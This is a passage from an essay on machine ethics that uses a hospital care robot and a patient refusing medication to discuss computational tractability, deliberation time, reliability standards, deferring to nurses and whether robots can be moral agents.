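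Morality often requires only an acceptable act, not the best one. Stenseke replied that someone must then justify what counts as acceptable. That is true, but people make such judgments all the time. A head nurse could reasonably be satisfied with a robot that asks before giving a drug to a patient who has refused it, even if a cleverer plan would have been slightly better for the patient.

These results also apply to people, insofar as human thinking is computation. Stenseke accepts this in his Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds that human moral thinking is limited to what people can feasibly compute, and that a moral theory meant to guide action should not demand more. He stresses that applying it to people depends on speculative assumptions about the mind. Either way, the results show that machines cannot be perfect, but not that they must do worse than people.

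These results also largely fail to address the relevance problem. Stenseke assumed that each moral problem was already well defined, and he noted that the usual comparison of computing times assumes an input without irrelevant information. In the planning example, somebody has already listed the 20 actions and supplied the oracle. The results therefore concern how an agent processes ethical information that it has already identified.

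Stenseke's discussion of learning comes closer to the relevance problem. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible worlds. Suppose a program predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, every method will be wrong half the time on average. Learning works in practice because the world has regularities and the learner's design favours rules that fit them.

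A standard formula shows how much such a design can help. If a learner considers |H| possible rules, and one of them is correct, it needs at most about

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

randomly chosen examples to keep its error rate below ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts could bear on a delivery, and we set both ε and δ at 0.05. If the learner considers every possible rule about those facts, the formula gives about 14.5 million examples. If it considers only rules that require certain facts to be true, require others to be false and ignore the rest, 500 are enough.

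The reduction comes from assuming that only certain kinds of rule are worth considering. Stenseke quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that the makers of a learning machine must build in "a framework determining what is relevant or interesting in its world". A language model gets much of that framework from its design and from the human-written text it is trained on. People also depend on a framework, which comes from evolution and upbringing, so needing one is not a defect specific to machines. But the 500 examples are enough only if the learner considers the right rule and the 20 facts include the ones that matter.

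### Thinking for too long

A machine can also fail by deliberating until it is too late to act. *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics* (Kasenberg, 2019) names this failure after an ethicist in the television comedy *The Good Place* who reasoned so exhaustively about every decision that he did little good and exasperated everyone around him.

Kasenberg developed an algorithm to help an agent violate its moral norms as little as possible when they conflict. It was fast with three or four norms but could take hours with seven or eight, because the time grew exponentially with the number of norms. If four norms took one second and eight took two hours, each extra norm would multiply the time by about nine, and ten norms would take about a week. A care robot could easily need ten, covering matters such as consent, pain, privacy, honesty and staff instructions. Kasenberg wrote that nobody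 could put such algorithms on a real robot and expect it to behave ethically.

His treatment of the trolley problem shows that the robot has to manage its time instead. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. If the trolley is miles away, there is hardly a dilemma, because the agent can walk over and warn the workers. If it is a few metres away, there is no time to decide anything. Between these extremes, the agent has to divide its time between weighing one death against five and looking for a way to save everyone, and working out how to divide it also takes time.

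Kasenberg suggested borrowing shortcuts from people, such as stopping at the first acceptable option. This shortens the calculation, but the result depends heavily on which options the robot considers first. A robot that considers only delivering now or delivering in ten minutes will decide quickly but miss the option of asking the patient. A default action is also useful, because the care robot can usually hold on to the tablets while it decides, though not for long if the patient is in severe pain.

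Moral deliberation by a machine need not be slow, and machines sometimes have a speed advantage over humans. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan compare a human driver with an autonomous car when each must suddenly choose between hitting a tree, which would kill the car's occupant, and continuing, which would kill a child. The driver can only act on instinct, but the autonomous car might have time to take moral considerations into account. This advantage depends on the car having recognized the child.

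### How good a machine has to be

None of these arguments shows that machines have a limit in principle that people lack. The version about reliability remains, but it needs a standard for how reliable a robot must be. A robot should not fail that standard for one oversight that a good nurse might also commit. Formosa and Ryan argue that machines could sometimes do better than people. Their example is EthEl, which the creators of GenEth designed to deal with patients who refuse their medicine. They think EthEl may be better placed than many people to decide what to do, because it takes account of the relevant principles and draws on expert judgement. In that scenario, though, the machine already has the information that the patient has refused.

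Matching the average nurse's error rate would still not be enough, because copies of a robot tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose nurses and robots each overlook one relevant refusal in a hundred. If a second nurse checks the first one's work and their oversights are independent, only one refusal in 10,000 will get past both. But an identical robot checking the first robot's work with the same records and methods will probably miss the same refusal. A hospital chain with 500 such robots could therefore repeat one oversight on every ward. However, engineers who find the fault can correct all 500 robots at once, which no one can do with nurses.

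Manipulation makes average error rates even less informative. A robot might fail on only one order in 10,000 during normal use, but a person who discovers that order can repeat it, and can use it on every copy of the robot. The operator in Briggs's story looked for weaknesses of this kind. People can also deceive nurses, but a lie that works on one nurse may not work on the next, and nurses can warn each other.

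A fair standard would therefore consider how often the robot makes mistakes, how serious they are, whether they occur together, and how the robot behaves when someone tries to mislead it. It should also compare the robot with the care patients would otherwise receive, which on an understaffed ward may mean a long wait. Formosa and Ryan make a similar point about autonomous cars, arguing that strict limits on them could leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers.

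### Restricting the machine and calling for help

A hospital does not have to let its robot face every problem alone. It can restrict what the robot does, have it ask for information, or have it defer to a person. Some versions of these remedies work even if the robot never notices that anything is wrong:

| Remedy | What the robot has to notice | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| It carries tablets in a locked box, which a nurse opens | Nothing | Whatever the nurse misses |
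| It asks every patient whether she wants the drug | Nothing before it asks | A confused "yes", or a "yes" from a patient who is saving her tablets |
| It calls a nurse when something on a list occurs | The things on the list | Anything nobody listed |
| It calls a nurse when it is uncertain | That it may be missing something | Facts it overlooked without becoming uncertain |

The locked box is an example of what the philosopher Scott Robbins calls envelopment. A dishwasher does its task inside a box, so it avoids the problems of a humanoid robot that might hit someone while washing up. The makers of an AI system can envelop it only if they know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. For autonomous cars, Robbins suggests special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that a person or animal could still get into such a zone, and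 that confining the cars to it would lose much of their benefit. The care robot's box is easier to defend, because a nurse is usually nearby and the robot still saves her the walk.

In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) recommends developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work. On a ward, this could mean finding out how nurses handle refusals before giving the robot any of that work. This would improve the list of triggers, but the list would still come from people.

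Asking every patient takes little effort, and it would catch the month-old refusal if the patient still objects. This answers part of the relevance problem, because the robot can ask without retrieving the record. But the robot must still decide what to do with the reply. A patient with a high fever may agree to anything, and the robot has to notice the fever before it can doubt her consent.

A robot that defers to people more often will miss fewer moral problems but take up more of their time. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 deliveries a week, and five of them involve a moral problem. If a nurse spends 30 seconds checking each delivery, the checks take more than eight hours. If the robot instead calls her only when it detects a trigger, it might catch three of the five and raise 40 false alarms. She would then spend about 22 minutes a week on checks, but two patients would receive tablets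 that somebody should have questioned. A hospital could estimate the number of missed cases by having a nurse review a random sample of deliveries, since that review doesn't depend on what the robot detects.

Formosa and Ryan argue that some machines need to make moral judgements themselves when handing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. This applies where doing nothing would allow harm, where one person's safety conflicts with another's, or where safety conflicts with a value such as autonomy. A patient who refuses her medicine presents a conflict between safety and autonomy, but on a staffed ward the robot can usually hand over the decision. A robot alone with a patient at home at night may have nobody to call. The case for machine judgement is strongest in that situation, but the remedies are also weakest there.

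### What failure would show about moral agency

If the care robot misses the refusal, it has been unreliable on that occasion, but it could still be a moral agent, just as a nurse who made the same mistake would be. We might blame the nurse for not looking, or excuse her because she had six other patients and no time. Stenseke thinks tractability can help with such judgements by separating wrongdoing from a lack of time, memory or knowledge. Reliability doesn't prove moral agency either, since cash machines are reliable but aren't moral agents.

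A pervasive failure to recognize moral reasons would matter more than an occasional one. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent roughly as an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. She argues that this requires the capacity for action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. A robot that hardly ever recognized a refusal as a reason, unless someone pointed it out, would seem to lack responsiveness to moral reasons. A robot that usually recognized refusals as reasons but sometimes failed to could still be responsive to them.

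If the robot is not responsible for its mistakes, people have to be. Formosa and Ryan compare the robot's owner or developer to a dog owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. They think regulation can settle who pays when nobody seems fully to blame. A hospital can therefore decide who is responsible for a missed refusal without first deciding whether its robot is a moral agent.

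Philosophers also disagree about whether a moral agent must be conscious. Semler focuses on phenomenal consciousness, or what it feels like to be in a state such as pain. Kenneth Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because without sentience they lack autonomy and cannot respond to reasons. Semler replies that the capacities on her list can exist without phenomenal consciousness. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport to Zurich because of that belief, without the belief feeling like anything. Her opponents can answer that understanding why cruelty is wrong is not much like knowing a fact about Switzerland, and may depend on knowing what suffering feels like.

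The dispute matters for whether a robot could be a full ethical agent in Moor's sense, which requires consciousness. Moor's explicit ethical agents do not need consciousness, and feeling pain would not by itself help a robot find an old temperature chart. Semler does accept that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that the contents of its mental states are available to other processes such as memory and reasoning. If the record of a refusal stays in storage while the robot decides what to do, its content is not available to the robot's reasoning, whether or not the robot can feel anything.
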